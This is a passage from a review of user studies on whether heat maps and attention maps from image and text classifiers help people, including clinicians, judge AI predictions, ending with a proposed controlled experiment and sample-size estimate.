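Müller's review found that heat maps sometimes improve people's performance but often have no effect or even do harm. Maps usually helped people judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer, only when the AI was wrong, and usually helped them judge the picture only when the AI was right. One likely reason for the second result is that a map points to useful evidence when the AI's answer is correct but draws attention away from it when the answer is wrong. If so, maps can improve people's average performance with an accurate classifier while making its rare mistakes harder to catch.

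The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect across the 68 studies, so people may not do better with a built-in map just because it is more faithful.

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) tested attention maps in experts' everyday work, but on text instead of images. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as randomized trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested a type and its probability, and the interface highlighted words according to the attention in the model's last layer.

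The experts found the probability helpful, rating it above 4 out of 5 on average for every type of article. Ratings for the highlighted words peaked at around 3 and depended on how the interface displayed the attention weights. For systematic reviews, the same kind of weights scored 2.58 when shown as background shading and 1.75 when shown as bars under the words. Shading also seemed less mentally demanding than plain text (37.2 against 46.1 on a workload questionnaire), but plain text was slightly less frustrating.

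Five people are too few to establish much about experts in general. The study produced 1,000 ratings of the highlights, but one expert who disliked them could account for 200 low ratings. The workload scores also varied so much that the difference between shading and plain text could easily be due to chance. Carvallo and colleagues report ratings but not the accuracy of the experts' decisions, so the highlights may have helped without the experts noticing, or the probability may have made them too trusting. The model was about 97% accurate in its own tests. At that rate, each expert would have seen only about six mistakes, too few to show whether the highlights helped catch them.

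### Studies with clinicians

The best clinical test of a built-in map comes from ophthalmology. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that detects early diabetic eye disease. It combines BagNet with a penalty on the total evidence, like the hybrid eye-disease model but without self-attention. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina under three conditions: without AI, with the classifier's prediction and confidence, and with both of these plus up to 12 boxes around the regions that contributed the most evidence.

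The second condition is needed to tell whether the boxes helped or only the prediction did. The researchers also included a substantial number of the classifier's mistakes, which made up 15 of the 60 photographs in each condition. They report that support from the system improved accuracy on mild disease by 17.5% and cut screening time by about 25%.

These results are encouraging for the hardest cases, but there were only six readers, and three of them were among the paper's authors. No condition included a post-hoc map. Djoumessi and colleagues compared their map with post-hoc maps of a ResNet-50, but only by checking how often the highlighted regions contained lesions. Their own map did better, at 96%. It is therefore a good guide to lesions, but doctors might have graded the photographs just as well with the other maps.

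Radiology studies more often use post-hoc maps, and their designs make it hard to isolate the map's effect. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. But the radiologists always saw the map on their second reading, and seeing an image again could by itself make them faster and more accurate.

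*MST-Net*, which predicts the stage of rectal tumors, avoids this problem better. Its three radiologists waited three weeks between readings and saw the cases in a new order. But they received only the predicted stage and its probability as help, so the result can't show whether a map is useful.

*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* describes a more specific use for heat maps. The researchers noticed that the maps of misclassified tumors often missed key features, so they warned radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the map focused beyond the tumor's edges or was mostly blue. The warning gave them a rule for noticing errors, which HIVE's participants lacked. However, the study compares radiologists with and without the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the warning helped.

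*Instance causal multiple instance learning for whole slide image classification* presents a built-in attention map as an intuitive aid for pathologists and includes an illustration of which regions of a tissue slide received attention. To find out whether the map helps, researchers would have to compare pathologists' diagnoses with and without it.

### An experiment that would compare the maps

None of these studies isolates the benefit of a built-in map over a post-hoc one. Baumhauer and colleagues compared the two but measured only preference. Kim and colleagues measured performance, but their maps came from different networks. Djoumessi and colleagues showed ophthalmologists only a built-in map.

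A fair comparison needs one trained classifier, so that the built-in and post-hoc maps explain the same predictions. BagNet would be suitable, with LIME as the post-hoc method. Grad-CAM would not work because, for BagNet, its map is almost the same as the built-in one. Researchers would randomly assign participants to see the built-in map, the post-hoc map, an uninformative map or no map. Every group would see the same pictures, labels and probabilities. The maps would use the same colors and highlight the same share of the picture, because changing only how the maps were displayed changed the medical experts' ratings.

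Participants would first study some predictions with their maps, then predict the classifier's labels for new pictures without maps. With maps again, they would then mark the predictions they thought were wrong and, finally, label pictures themselves. Some pictures should have misleading backgrounds. The researchers should report results separately for right and wrong predictions, because a map may help people with one and hinder them with the other. Clinicians are harder to recruit, so each could work under every condition, in varying order and several weeks apart.

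The experiment would also have to be large. If participants' scores have a standard deviation σ and the true difference between two groups is δ, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

In HIVE, people's accuracy at finding a bird's correct label using BagNet's maps had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 490 people per group. A study with groups of 50, as in HIVE, could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more.

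A hospital choosing between two complete systems would also need results from a group that used an ordinary network with a post-hoc map. If that group did worse than the one using BagNet and its built-in map, the hospital would have a reason to choose BagNet, but the difference could be due to the network rather than the map.
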